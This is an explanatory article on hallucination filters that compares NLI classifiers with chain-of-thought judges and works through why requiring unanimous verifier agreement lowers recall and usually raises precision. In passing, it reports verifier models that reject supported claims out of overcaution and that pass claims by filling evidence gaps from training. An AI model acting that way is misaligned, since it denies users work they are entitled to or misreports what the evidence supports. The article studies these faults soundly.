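# Unanimous voting between fact-checking models: how requiring agreement trades recall for precision

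## How a claim is checked, and by what kinds of model

Large language models sometimes write fluent statements that nothing in their source material supports, known as hallucinations. A hallucination filter is a program that checks the generated text before it reaches the reader. It breaks the text into short claims, compares each claim with some evidence, and passes only those the evidence supports. Each comparison is made by a model called a verifier, which takes a claim and a piece of evidence and returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim. Verifiers make mistakes too, and one remedy is to run several of them and pass a claim only if they all find it supported. The benefits and drawbacks of this remedy depend on how a single verifier works and which mistakes it tends to make.

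### What "unsupported" means

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a claim as supported if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to the document, [claim]." Otherwise the claim is unsupported, whether the document contradicts it, the claim misrepresents the document, or the document doesn't address the subject.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) counts a claim as unsupported if it does not follow from the document, even if it happens to be true. Suppose a hospital letter mentions that a patient takes metformin, and a model's summary of the letter adds that the patient has type 2 diabetes. The guess may well be right, since doctors usually prescribe metformin for that condition, but it is unsupported because the letter gives no diagnosis. The rule is strict because a language model's inventions tend to be plausible,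 and a verifier that accepted plausible claims would accept many of them.

Checking a claim against world knowledge is a different task from checking it against a supplied document. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the web page for the LLM-AggreFact benchmark for verifiers, distinguishes the two. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a supplied document supports a statement, while other researchers test whether a model gets facts right without a document. Both groups use the word "hallucination". Some claims can only be checked against the document. A fact-checking prompt in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical AI evaluation, separates general medical assertions from statements about one patient's case, on the grounds that no external source can confirm statements about the patient.

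### Splitting a sentence into atomic claims

A generated sentence can state several facts and get only one wrong. A filter therefore usually starts by splitting the text into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each. A prompt in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) gives this example: "There is a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe." (A consolidation is a patch of lung that has filled with fluid or other material.) The sentence splits into five claims: there is a consolidation, it is dense, it is on the left, it is in a lobe, and it is in the lower part of the left lung. If the evidence is a radiologist's report that describes a consolidation in that lobe but doesn't mention its density, four claims pass and the claim about density fails. A verifier checking the whole sentence would have to either reject the four supported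 claims or accept the unsupported one.

The splitting can go wrong. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) defines an atomic claim as a single assertion that cannot be divided further and that stands alone without ambiguity. These two requirements are in tension. *MedScore* (2025) lists typical faults. Some claims lose a condition from the original sentence, so a remark about people who have trouble getting pregnant becomes one about people in general. Others replace "your wrist" with "it", and a verifier cannot tell what "it" refers to.

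Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, think that splitting answers into atomic claims is a bigger problem in medicine. A laboratory value means little without its reference range, and "A because B" can split into two claims that are each correct even though the "because" was wrong. They propose checking somewhat larger units, which they call snippets. In their data, 276 medical answers yielded 5,755 atomic claims, about 21 per answer, which they regrouped into 2,524 snippets.

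Splitting claims also does little to improve the accuracy of the verdicts, at least when the claims are already short. When Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims in their test sets first, the average scores of ten verifiers changed by half a point or less. Splitting helps by locating the error, so that the filter can delete one fact and keep those around it. A bad split does harm that extra verifiers cannot easily undo, since they all receive the same defective claim.

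### How an NLI classifier reaches a verdict

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one short text, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradict it, or be neutral towards it. An NLI classifier is a fairly small model trained for this task on large collections of labelled pairs.

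To check a claim with a natural language inference classifier, a programmer enters the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The classifier returns three probabilities that add up to one, without a written explanation. For instance, it might return 0.91 for entailment, 0.07 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. The program compares the entailment probability with a threshold, so this claim would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.95.

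Documents complicate matters. NLI classifiers take in a limited stretch of text at once, and most of their training pairs are single sentences. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, dealt with this in a typical way. Their program first ranks the sentences of the source by relevance to the claim, using similarity of meaning and overlap of words, and keeps the top five. The classifier then scores each of the five against the claim separately, with no access to the other four. Finally the program combines the results. If R is a sentence's relevance score, e its entailment probability and c its contradiction probability, the support score is

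P = Σ Re ÷ (Σ Re + Σ Rc),

with each sum running over the five sentences. The program labels the claim as supported if P is at least 0.52.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues deliberately left the neutral probabilities out of the formula, so that one sentence with strong support would not be outweighed by four irrelevant ones. But this means a claim can pass without any evidence. Suppose that none of the five sentences bears on the claim, and that each scores 0.94 for neutral, 0.04 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction. Then P is 0.04 ÷ 0.06, or about 0.67, and the claim passes. The program can return "not enough evidence" only when P falls between 0.48 and 0.52. The team had tuned the threshold on 166 claims, every one of which had evidence for or against it. On their main benchmark, half of the 2,035 claims lacked evidence, and the classifier scored 0.32 on macro-F1, a measure from 0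 to 1 that averages performance over the three labels. The best of three small language models scored 0.79. The formula probably explains a good part of the classifier's low score, so the result should not count wholly against the classifier itself.

Evidence can also get lost before the classifier runs. For about 6% of claims in the tuning set, the five sentences that the program kept included none of the annotated evidence.

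### How a chain-of-thought judge reaches a verdict

A chain-of-thought judge is a large language model prompted to reason in writing about the evidence before it gives a verdict. It needs no training for the task, only instructions, which can be elaborate. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers that cite guidelines, the prompt tells the model to act as an evidence auditor and gives it a question, a claim and a quotation. The model must treat the quotation as the only source of support and not use outside knowledge. If it cannot choose between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

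The claim and the evidence follow the prompt. The evidence is often the whole document in one piece, so that the model can combine facts from different sentences. The model then writes its reasoning and ends with a label, which a program extracts.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, give an example where writing out the reasoning helps. The claim is that water boils at 100°C, and the document gives the boiling point as 212°F. A verifier with seven billion parameters that returned only a verdict rejected the claim, while one with one billion parameters that wrote out the conversion accepted it. However, the smaller model's reasoning equates 100°C with 100°F early on, then with 212°F two sentences later, with no mention of the error. The verdict was right even though the reasoning was partly wrong, which is a reason for caution about treating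 the written reasoning as an explanation of the verdict.

Judges of this kind often don't provide a usable probability. Do Rosario and Atef requested one from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of 2026, but the provider's interface rejected the request. An operator can make an NLI classifier stricter by raising its threshold, but with a judge that returns only a label, the operator has to rewrite the prompt and test the result. Cost also differs. The maintainers of LLM-AggreFact put the price of checking their benchmark at up to $100 with GPT-4, compared with as little as $1 with small models on one's own hardware. Those prices are old, but a model that writes a paragraph per claim is still more expensive.

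### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To compare verifiers one needs to count two kinds of error separately. Do Rosario and Atef gave GPT-6 Astra 495 claims that human annotators had already labelled. (Their prompt forbade written reasoning, so this was a language-model verifier but not a chain-of-thought judge.) The rates they published work out to these counts:

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
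|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 218 | 79 | 297 |
| Unsupported claims | 28 | 170 | 198 |
| Total | 246 | 249 | 495 |

Precision is the share of passed claims that are supported, here 218 of 246 (88.6%). Recall is the share of supported claims that the verifier passes, here 218 of 297 (73.4%). The false-accept rate is the share of unsupported claims that it passes, here 28 of 198 (14.1%). The base rate is the share of claims that are supported before any filtering, here 297 of 495 (60%). Support is the "positive" outcome throughout. Some researchers count hallucination as positive instead, so their "recall" is the share of unsupported claims caught. A reader who confuses the two conventions will get the comparison backwards.

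Recall and the false-accept rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so they do not change with the relative sizes of the rows. Precision is calculated from both rows, so it does change. In the data of Iqbal and colleagues, 13.6% of the snippets from medical answers were false as general medical statements. That figure measures truth rather than support from a document, but it is a rough guide to how often such answers are wrong. If 864 of 1,000 claims are supported, a base rate of 86.4%, a verifier with the same recall and false-accept rate as in the table passes about 634 supported claims and 19 unsupported ones, for a precision of 97%. The eight-point rise in precision comes entirely from the smaller share of unsupported claims, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without its base rate.

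### Where each kind goes wrong

Critics often say that NLI classifiers miss support when it is spread over several sentences, and that language models fill gaps in the evidence with something from their training. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, September 2025) tested both complaints.

The researchers assembled 1,625 claims, each of which needs several pieces of evidence, about three to five on average. The claims came from four existing datasets: EntailmentBank (school science), WiCE (Wikipedia statements), and HotpotQA and MuSiQue (questions that take several steps to answer, rewritten as statements). The researchers then built four kinds of evidence set: the complete evidence, the complete evidence plus distracting facts, only part of the evidence, and a mix that did not contain all the evidence. The right verdict was "entailed" for the first two and "not entailed" for the others,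 so half the cases were positive. Most of the language models received a short, direct prompt, and the researchers also tried a chain-of-thought prompt with GPT-4o.

| Precision / recall, % | EntailmentBank | WiCE | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier (xlarge) | 84.3 / 87.1 | 96.5 / 53.3 | 91.5 / 80.7 | 88.5 / 48.7 |
| NLI classifier (xxlarge) | 86.8 / 76.3 | 96.9 / 43.9 | 93.6 / 79.3 | 95.4 / 35.1 |
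| Llama 3.1 8B, direct prompt | 56.7 / 96.0 | 64.2 / 87.6 | 73.6 / 82.5 | 77.5 / 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompt | 79.7 / 84.7 | 96.0 / 41.6 | 94.9 / 67.3 | 94.5 / 29.1 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 63.6 / 97.2 | 88.1 / 66.0 | 83.5 / 83.8 | 82.9 / 49.8 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 73.1 / 88.5 | 90.6 / 52.5 | 85.1 / 79.9 | 86.0 / 50.2 |

The NLI classifiers rarely passed an unsupported claim, but on WiCE and MuSiQue they rejected roughly half or more of the supported ones. GPT-4o with the direct prompt tended to pass too many claims, most clearly on EntailmentBank, where more than a third of those it passed were unsupported. When part of the evidence was missing, it still passed 66% of the claims there, compared with 21% for the smaller NLI classifier. One of the test claims is that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer. Given only the fact that the northern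 hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet both returned "entailed". Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were drawing on internal knowledge. This is consistent with the effect being strongest on elementary science, which appears many times in the training data of any such model.

The EntailmentBank figure probably overstates the fault somewhat. The complete evidence for the sunlight claim includes the statement that a hemisphere of the earth is a kind of place. Removing only that statement makes the evidence incomplete under the test's rules, though hardly any human reader would miss it. It is unclear how many of the "incomplete" sets have such trivial gaps. The researchers also acknowledge that they assumed each claim has a single correct set of evidence, when in practice it may have several.

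Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception to the contrast between the two kinds of model. On WiCE its precision and recall are almost the same as the larger NLI classifier's, and on MuSiQue its recall is lower than that of either NLI classifier. Strictness therefore doesn't depend only on whether a model is an NLI classifier, and pairing a "strict" verifier with a "lenient" one requires measuring both first. Writing out its reasoning also made GPT-4o stricter. Precision rose on all four datasets and recall fell on three, though the model still passed 43% of the incomplete EntailmentBank cases, down from 66%. When the prompt included the NLI classifier's verdict as a hint, the language models likewise got better at rejecting incomplete evidence and worse at accepting complete evidence.

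Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for gap-filling by deleting evidence. They asked language models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. On FEVER, a large collection of claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini retained 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion, when the right answer should normally have become "not enough information". Some of that is legitimate, because another sentence in the article may support the claim just as well. That explanation is less plausible after four deletions, when GPT-4o-mini still retained 22% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retained under 2%. Training can also reduce gap-filling. When the team fine-tuned a small Llama model on examples with the evidence removed,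 it retained less than 1% of its accuracy after a single deletion.

Judges that reason in writing can be too strict as well as too generous. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the errors of their one-billion-parameter reasoning verifier and found that on scientific claims the largest group, 41% of errors, came from overcaution. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. On general claims, it also failed to combine information from several sentences, a weakness people usually attribute to NLI classifiers. Larger models may distribute their errors differently.

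Verifiers have improved since these tests, but a single one is still far from reliable. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell a rival checker, report in *GauntletScore* (2026) that in November 2026 the best published single model averaged about 79.5% balanced accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of unsupported claims rejected.

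## The unanimity rule and the rules it is confused with

Under the unanimity rule, a filter passes a claim only if every verifier finds the claim supported. Let v be 1 if a verifier finds the claim supported and 0 if it returns anything else. With n verifiers, the filter passes the claim when

v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND vₙ = 1,

so a single 0 is enough for rejection. An NLI classifier's "neutral" counts as 0 even though the classifier has found no contradiction, and so does a language model's "not enough evidence".

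In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) applied the rule to an NLI classifier and a chain-of-thought judge and called it "Unanimous Voting". Medical researchers use the same logic to combine diagnostic tests. Its names there include the "all heuristic" and the "believe-the-negative rule" (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025, *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*).

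### Four claims, two verifiers

Suppose a hospital letter reads: "Mrs Lee came to the hospital on 3 May. She took amoxicillin for seven days for pneumonia. She went home on 12 May." An NLI classifier and a chain-of-thought judge check four claims from a summary of the letter, with these (invented) verdicts:

| Claim | Truth | NLI classifier | Judge | Unanimity rule | Unanimous-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
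| Mrs Lee had pneumonia | supported | supported | supported | pass | pass |
| She spent nine nights in hospital | supported | unsupported | supported | reject | pass |
| Her pneumonia lasted seven days | unsupported | supported | unsupported | reject | pass |
| She smokes | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | reject | reject |

The classifier reads one sentence at a time, so it misses the claim about nine nights, which follows only from the two dates together. It also mistakes the length of the treatment for the length of the illness. The unanimity rule rejects both unsupported claims, but it also rejects the supported claim about nine nights.

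The last column shows the opposite rule, unanimous-flag, which rejects a claim only if every verifier finds it unsupported. This rule keeps the claim about the nine nights but also lets through the one about the seven-day illness. The two rules give different results only when the verifiers disagree. If both verifiers had accepted the claim about smoking, it would have passed under either rule.

Some filters pass a claim if any single verifier labels it "supported", which is a logical OR over the "supported" verdicts. This is equivalent to the unanimous-flag rule, because a claim fails only when every verifier votes against it.

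The judge happens to be right about all four claims here. An operator who knew that would drop the classifier and not need a combination rule, but in practice the operator knows only that each verifier is sometimes wrong.

### What "high precision" refers to

Afzal and colleagues recommend unanimous voting for applications that need "high precision". This is good advice if precision refers to the passed claims. But many people who build hallucination detectors count precision over flags, as the share of rejected claims that really are unsupported. On the four claims the two measures point in opposite directions:

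| | Unanimity rule | Unanimous-flag rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passed claims that are supported | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Supported claims that pass | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Flagged claims that are unsupported | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Unsupported claims that get flagged | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The unanimity rule raises the recall of error detection but usually lowers the precision of the flags, because the flags it adds are the disputed ones. Precision over passes and precision over flags can differ widely even for one verifier. For the 495 GPT-6 Astra verdicts counted in the previous section, precision is 88.6% over passes and 68.3% over flags (170 of 249).

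In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that their detector at Microsoft flagged 25 of 630 key points in a set of summaries. A human checker confirmed 15 of the flags, for a precision of 60%. Requiring every verifier to approve each key point would lower this figure. A team that wanted to raise it, perhaps because users were tired of false alarms, would need the unanimous-flag rule and would have to accept that more hallucinations got through. The 60% doesn't measure how many of the other 605 key points were wrong.

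Medical names for the rules cause the same confusion. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the AND rule "Both+" and the OR rule "Any+". Both+ is the unanimity rule if the plus sign means "supported", but the unanimous-flag rule if it means "hallucination detected". Hobbs and Hinson's checker is closer to the unanimous-flag rule, because it counts a contradiction only when two of its models agree on it.

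### Re-reading the failures: MAM-AI

In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) used the unanimous-flag rule to evaluate a medical question-answering app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Ren tested three language models with three prompts each on 2,989 questions. The models received the relevant guideline passages with each question, and Ren wanted to know how often their answers contradicted the passages or went beyond them.

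Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, read every answer and returned a pass or a fail. Ren describes it as catching almost everything but flagging far too much. Only 36% to 57% of the answers it failed were genuine hallucinations, depending on the model and prompt, because it also failed answers that were incomplete or declined to help. GPT-5 then re-read every failed answer and classified it as a contradiction, an unsupported addition, an omission, a refusal or unclear. Ren counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations.

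An answer therefore counted as hallucinated only if both models flagged it. GPT-5 never read the answers that Lynx had passed, but this did not affect the outcome, because those answers would have passed whatever GPT-5 concluded. Böttcher and colleagues similarly note that giving a second medical test only to people whose first result does not settle the outcome produces the same error rates as giving everyone both tests, and takes fewer tests. According to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, HIV testing works this way, with a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one for those who test positive. With language models, the results stay the same only if the second model reaches the verdict it would have reached alone, and a prompt that reveals the first verdict may change the second.

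Which rule a two-stage pipeline follows depends on which answers the second verifier checks. If it rechecks only the answers that failed, it can cancel flags but not add them, so the pipeline follows the unanimous-flag rule. The pipeline follows the unanimity rule if the second verifier rechecks only the answers that passed, because it can then only add flags. A pipeline that follows the unanimity rule would normally run the NLI classifier first, since it takes less compute than the judge, and send the judge only the claims that passed.

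Ren re-read the failures to compare the models fairly, because a count that included refusals would have penalised the cautious ones. For the model and prompt that the app uses, the two-stage check found 99 hallucinated answers out of 2,989, or 3.3%.

This procedure cannot find hallucinations that Lynx missed. To estimate how many there were, Ren had GPT-5 recheck 50 of the answers Lynx had passed for each combination of model and prompt, then extrapolated. The estimated hallucination rate rose to 23% for the app's own combination, and from under 1% to 96% for the largest model with the most elaborate prompt. Ren distrusts these estimates because GPT-5 marked clinically sound remarks as unsupported whenever they were not in the three supplied passages, and long answers contain more such remarks.

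That objection is only partly convincing. A sound remark is still unsupported, strictly speaking, if the passages do not contain it, and a long answer has more chances to include one. Fifty answers are too few for a precise figure, but the gap between 3% and 23% suggests that Lynx missed many unsupported additions.

In another part of the evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 re-examined 31 answers that a different judge had flagged as dangerous, and found about four false alarms. It did not re-examine the unflagged answers, so the check could only lower the count of dangerous answers.

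### Majorities

A filter can pass a claim when at least k of its n verifiers find it supported. The unanimity rule sets k to n. The unanimous-flag rule sets k to 1, so any single vote passes a claim. Majority voting sets k to the smallest whole number above half of n. Values between that number and n let a minority veto a claim, and the choice of k determines how large the minority must be. With two verifiers, majority voting and unanimity are the same rule, because one vote out of two is only a tie. With three, a claim that two verifiers support passes under majority voting but fails under unanimity.

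Majority voting also has a different aim, which is to be right as often as possible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces the usual case for it to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to the theorem, if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the panel grows. A wrong pass counts the same as a wrong rejection here. The unanimity rule may well produce more mistakes in total, in return for fewer wrong passes.

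In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had committees of one to six language models review database queries that other models had written, and accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. They chose unanimity because a wrong query that gets through can silently corrupt an analysis, while a good query that the committee rejects just goes to a human reviewer.

They also argue that the judges' errors can be correlated, and that a simple majority can amplify a bias the judges share. This is a weaker argument for unanimity, since judges who all share a bias will be unanimous. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines 27 cases in which a majority of three judges gave a firm verdict for or against a claim, although the evidence conflicted and the instructions allowed them to say so. In 13 of the cases one judge dissented, so a unanimity requirement would have prevented the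 verdict. In the other 14 all three judges made the same mistake.

### Repeated questions and whole texts

An operator can also apply the same formula to a single judge, asking it the same question five times and passing the claim only if all five answers are "supported". If random sampling is off, the answers will normally be identical and the extra votes change nothing. With sampling on, repetition exposes claims on which the judge's answers vary, but not a mistake the judge makes every time, such as using its training to fill a particular gap in the evidence.

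Consistency can also serve as a substitute for evidence. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, question language models about facts in a generated text and look for conflicting answers, both within one model and across models. Their method consults no external source, whereas the unanimity rule combines verdicts that each rest on evidence.

Another common "all must pass" rule applies to claims rather than verifiers. In one of Wang and colleagues' detectors, GPT-4 checks a text sentence by sentence, and the whole text fails if GPT-4 judges any sentence to be hallucinated. The unanimity rule requires every verifier to approve a given claim, whereas this whole-text rule requires one verifier to approve every claim in the text.

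The whole-text rule becomes very strict as texts get longer. Medical answers in the MedSNIP data averaged about 21 atomic claims. If a verifier passes 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will pass a fully supported 21-claim answer only about 34% of the time (0.95 to the power of 21). A filter that also required two verifiers to agree on every claim would pass even fewer. Reports that a "unanimous" filter rejects most of its input are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it rejects individual claims or whole texts.

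### When the verifiers disagree

The unanimity rule treats disagreement as rejection. The alternative is to mark a disputed claim as undecided, then either have a person or another model settle it or leave it out of the count. The choice greatly affects the scores. On the four claims about Mrs Lee, counting disagreement as rejection gives a recall of 50%. Setting the two disputed claims aside leaves one correct pass and one correct rejection, so precision and recall are both 100%, but half the claims have no verdict. Scores that exclude disputed claims mean little unless the share of claims set aside is also reported.

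Researchers don't always use "abstain" to mean the second option. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues write that their combined checker abstains when its two models disagree, but it returns the label "not enough evidence", which they score as right or wrong like any other. A filter would treat that label as a rejection.

Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, did leave disputed cases out. They were measuring how often models that describe images mention objects that aren't in the picture. Small language models read each description and answered, for each of 80 kinds of object, whether the description implied that the object was there. Three sizes of one model, FLAN-T5, each answered three wordings of the question, which made nine votes. The nine were thus partly different verifiers and partly repeated questioning, all within one family of models. Kaul and colleagues accepted an answer,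 yes or no, only if all nine votes agreed, and ignored the case otherwise. They also tried requiring eight votes, and a simple majority of five, which leaves nothing undecided. Results for three of the image models were:

| Image model | Votes required | Cases ignored, % | Precision, % | Recall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 9 | 2.5 | 70.8 | 74.3 |
| | 8 | 1.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| | 5 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 77.2 |
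| MiniGPT-4 | 9 | 2.9 | 81.7 | 59.8 |
| | 8 | 1.8 | 80.8 | 61.1 |
| | 5 | 0.0 | 74.8 | 64.9 |
| Otter-Image | 9 | 8.5 | 33.0 | 31.2 |
| | 8 | 4.8 | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| | 5 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 34.7 |

Precision in this table is the share of mentioned objects that are in the picture, and recall is the share of objects in the picture that the description mentions. Both measure the image models' performance, so they don't directly show how accurate the nine-vote checker was. But the treatment of disputed cases affects both scores, and all ten image models had higher precision and lower recall under unanimity than under a simple majority. Most of the change came from raising the requirement from five votes to eight, and requiring the ninth added little. The ranking of the image models hardly changed.

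The ignored 2.5% of the 400,000 cases per image model amounts to 10,000 cases, and these are probably among the hardest. A typical picture contains only a few of the 80 kinds of object, so the answer to nearly all the questions is an easy "no". Otter-Image's precision rose seven points when its disputed cases were left out. The small language models may have misread those descriptions, or Otter-Image may have described those pictures especially badly. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

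A developer can also leave the disagreement visible. In *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents* (2024), the developers ran five checkers on the generated answers and decided to show users each checker's assessment. One failed check is a reason to examine the answer closely, and two or more indicate serious problems.

### Several sources of evidence

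A filter can require every verifier to agree while accepting support from any one of several sources. Afzal and colleagues first check a claim against the document it came from, and if it fails, they check it against Wikipedia. Both verifiers must agree that the claim is supported, but the support can come from either source.

The order in which the filter combines sources and verifiers matters. Suppose the NLI classifier finds support for a claim only in the document, and the judge finds it only in Wikipedia. If the filter requires both verifiers to find support in the same source, it rejects the claim. If it first checks whether each verifier found support in any source, and then requires that both did, the claim passes. The second order can never pass fewer claims than the first.

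Adding a source also changes what a pass means. A filter that must guarantee that claims are faithful to one document cannot count support from Wikipedia, no matter how many verifiers agree that the support exists.

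## Why recall cannot rise and precision usually does

Requiring a second verifier to agree can only remove claims from the set the first one passed, so recall cannot rise, whatever the verifiers are and however their errors are related. Whether precision rises depends on which claims the second verifier removes.

### The part that needs no assumption

Let A be the set of claims that the first verifier passes, and B the set that the second passes. The unanimity rule passes only the claims in both sets, A ∩ B. This intersection is a subset of both A and B, so the rule never passes a claim that either verifier rejected.

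The number of supported claims is fixed, and two verifiers that must agree pass at most as many of them as either passes alone, so recall falls or stays level. The same is true of unsupported claims, so the false-accept rate also falls or stays level. However many verifiers a panel has, its recall is never higher than that of the member with the lowest recall. Precision is harder to predict because the numbers of supported and unsupported claims that pass can both fall.

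This argument applies when each verifier's verdicts stay fixed. If an operator adds a second verifier and also loosens the first one's threshold, recall can rise.

How far recall falls depends on how much the verifiers' rejections overlap. Suppose each of two verifiers rejects 10% of the supported claims. If they reject the same ones, recall stays at 90%. If they reject entirely different ones, recall drops to 80%. In general, if one verifier passes a share a of some group of claims and the other passes a share b, the share that both pass lies between

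max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

Statisticians call these limits the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. Böttcher and colleagues give the version for n tests, in which the lower limit is the sum of the n rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Narrowing the limits requires some knowledge of how the tests' errors overlap. Even for a small panel the limits are wide. If five verifiers each pass 90% of supported claims, the share that all five pass could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

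### When precision rises

Suppose the first verifier passes T supported claims and F unsupported ones. The second then passes a share s of the T claims and a share u of the F claims. Precision changes from T ÷ (T + F) to sT ÷ (sT + uF). The change is easier to see in odds, the number of supported passes per unsupported pass:

odds after = (T ÷ F) × (s ÷ u).

Precision therefore rises if s is greater than u, that is, if the second verifier passes supported claims more often than unsupported ones among the claims that the first verifier passes. The base rate affects the size of the change in precision but not its direction.

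This condition is easy to meet. On average, a second verifier that decided by coin toss would pass half of each group, which would halve recall and leave precision unchanged. Any verifier that does better than chance on the remaining claims raises precision.

Unsupported claims that have already fooled one verifier are probably harder to catch than average. Viola and Jones (2004) describe a similar effect in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*. Their face detector is a chain of classifiers, each of which examines only the parts of an image that all the earlier ones passed. These parts are harder than average, so a later classifier makes more false detections at any given rate of finding faces. A verifier's score on a general benchmark may therefore overstate its value as a second check.

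The condition can fail even when both verifiers are good. Take 1,000 claims, of which 800 are supported, and two verifiers that each pass 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. The first passes 720 supported claims and 60 unsupported ones, for a precision of 92.3%. Suppose the second wrongly passes the same 60, perhaps because both are language models that fill the same gaps from their training, but its errors on supported claims are independent of the first one's. It then passes 90% of the 720 supported claims, or 648, and all 60 unsupported ones. Requiring agreement therefore lowers precision from 92.3% to 91.5% and recall from 90% to 81%.

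The fall in precision is small, and with these pass rates it could not be much larger. Under the Boole–Fréchet limits, the worst case is 640 supported passes and 60 unsupported ones, a precision of 91.4%, and the best case is 100%. The main danger is that the operator loses recall without gaining precision.

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe the same exception for medical tests in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*. They write that requiring two positive results tends to raise precision, but may not if the tests' results are highly correlated, and more strongly in one group (people with the disease or people without it) than in the other. They cite *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (1989) for this.

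### A thousand claims

The calculation is simple if the two verifiers' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a claim is supported, knowing one verdict doesn't help predict the other. Then s is the second verifier's recall, u is its false-accept rate, and the pair's recall and false-accept rate are the products of the individual rates. Böttcher and colleagues write that the medical literature often assumes independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another. Neither reason is evidence that the assumption is true, and correlated errors usually make the gain smaller than the calculation suggests.

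With the same 1,000 claims and the same pass rates, two independent verifiers both pass 0.9 × 0.9 × 800 = 648 supported claims and 0.3 × 0.3 × 200 = 18 unsupported ones. Precision rises from 92.3% to 97.3%, and recall falls from 90% to 81%.

The claims start at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of being supported. Each verifier passes supported claims three times as often as unsupported ones, so each multiplies the odds by three, first to 12 to 1 and then to 36 to 1. Medical statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio of a positive result. *Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests* (Macaskill, Walter and colleagues, 2002) uses likelihood ratios to compare a combined test with its components, because combining tests involves a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity and the ratios account for both.

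But odds don't measure how many supported claims the filter rejects. The loss per error stopped measures this more directly. It is the number of supported claims newly rejected divided by the number of unsupported claims newly stopped. Here the second verifier rejects another 72 supported claims and stops another 42 unsupported ones, so the loss is 72 ÷ 42, or about 1.7. Because this is more than 1, adding the second verifier raises the total number of mistakes, from 140 (80 wrong rejections and 60 wrong passes) to 170 (152 and 18).

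The result is quite different if only half of the claims are supported. One verifier then passes 450 supported claims and 150 unsupported ones, a precision of 75%. Two pass 405 and 45, which raises precision to 90%, while recall still falls from 90% to 81%. The second verifier rejects 45 supported claims and 105 unsupported ones, or about 0.43 supported claims lost per error stopped, and total mistakes fall from 200 to 140. The verifiers are no better than before, but they have more unsupported claims to stop and fewer supported ones to lose.

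This matters when reading benchmarks, which often contain far more unsupported claims than real text does. About half of the INTEGROUND cases were positive, for instance. At a base rate of 86.4%, as in the MedSNIP data, the loss per error stopped in this example is 2.7. An operator who measured this loss on a balanced benchmark would expect about a sixth of that.

Medical advice on when to require agreement doesn't carry over directly. Böttcher and colleagues conclude that requiring every test to be positive works best for rare conditions, where most errors are false positives, and they favour accepting any single positive for common ones. In a hallucination filter, the "positive" result is "supported", which is usually common. By that rule of thumb, most filters should use the unanimous-flag rule, which passes a claim if any model supports it. The argument for requiring unanimous support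 has to be that wrong passes do more harm than wrong flags, which the rule of thumb doesn't take into account.

### Adding more verifiers

Each additional independent verifier multiplies the number of supported claims that pass by 0.9 and the number of unsupported claims that pass by 0.3. In the table below, the loss per error stopped is for the last verifier added, and the first row compares one verifier with no filter.

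| Verifiers | Recall, % | Precision, % (80% supported) | Loss per error stopped | Precision, % (50% supported) | Loss per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 92.3 | 0.57 | 75.0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 81 | 97.3 | 1.7 | 90.0 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 73 | 99.1 | 5.1 | 96.4 | 1.3 |
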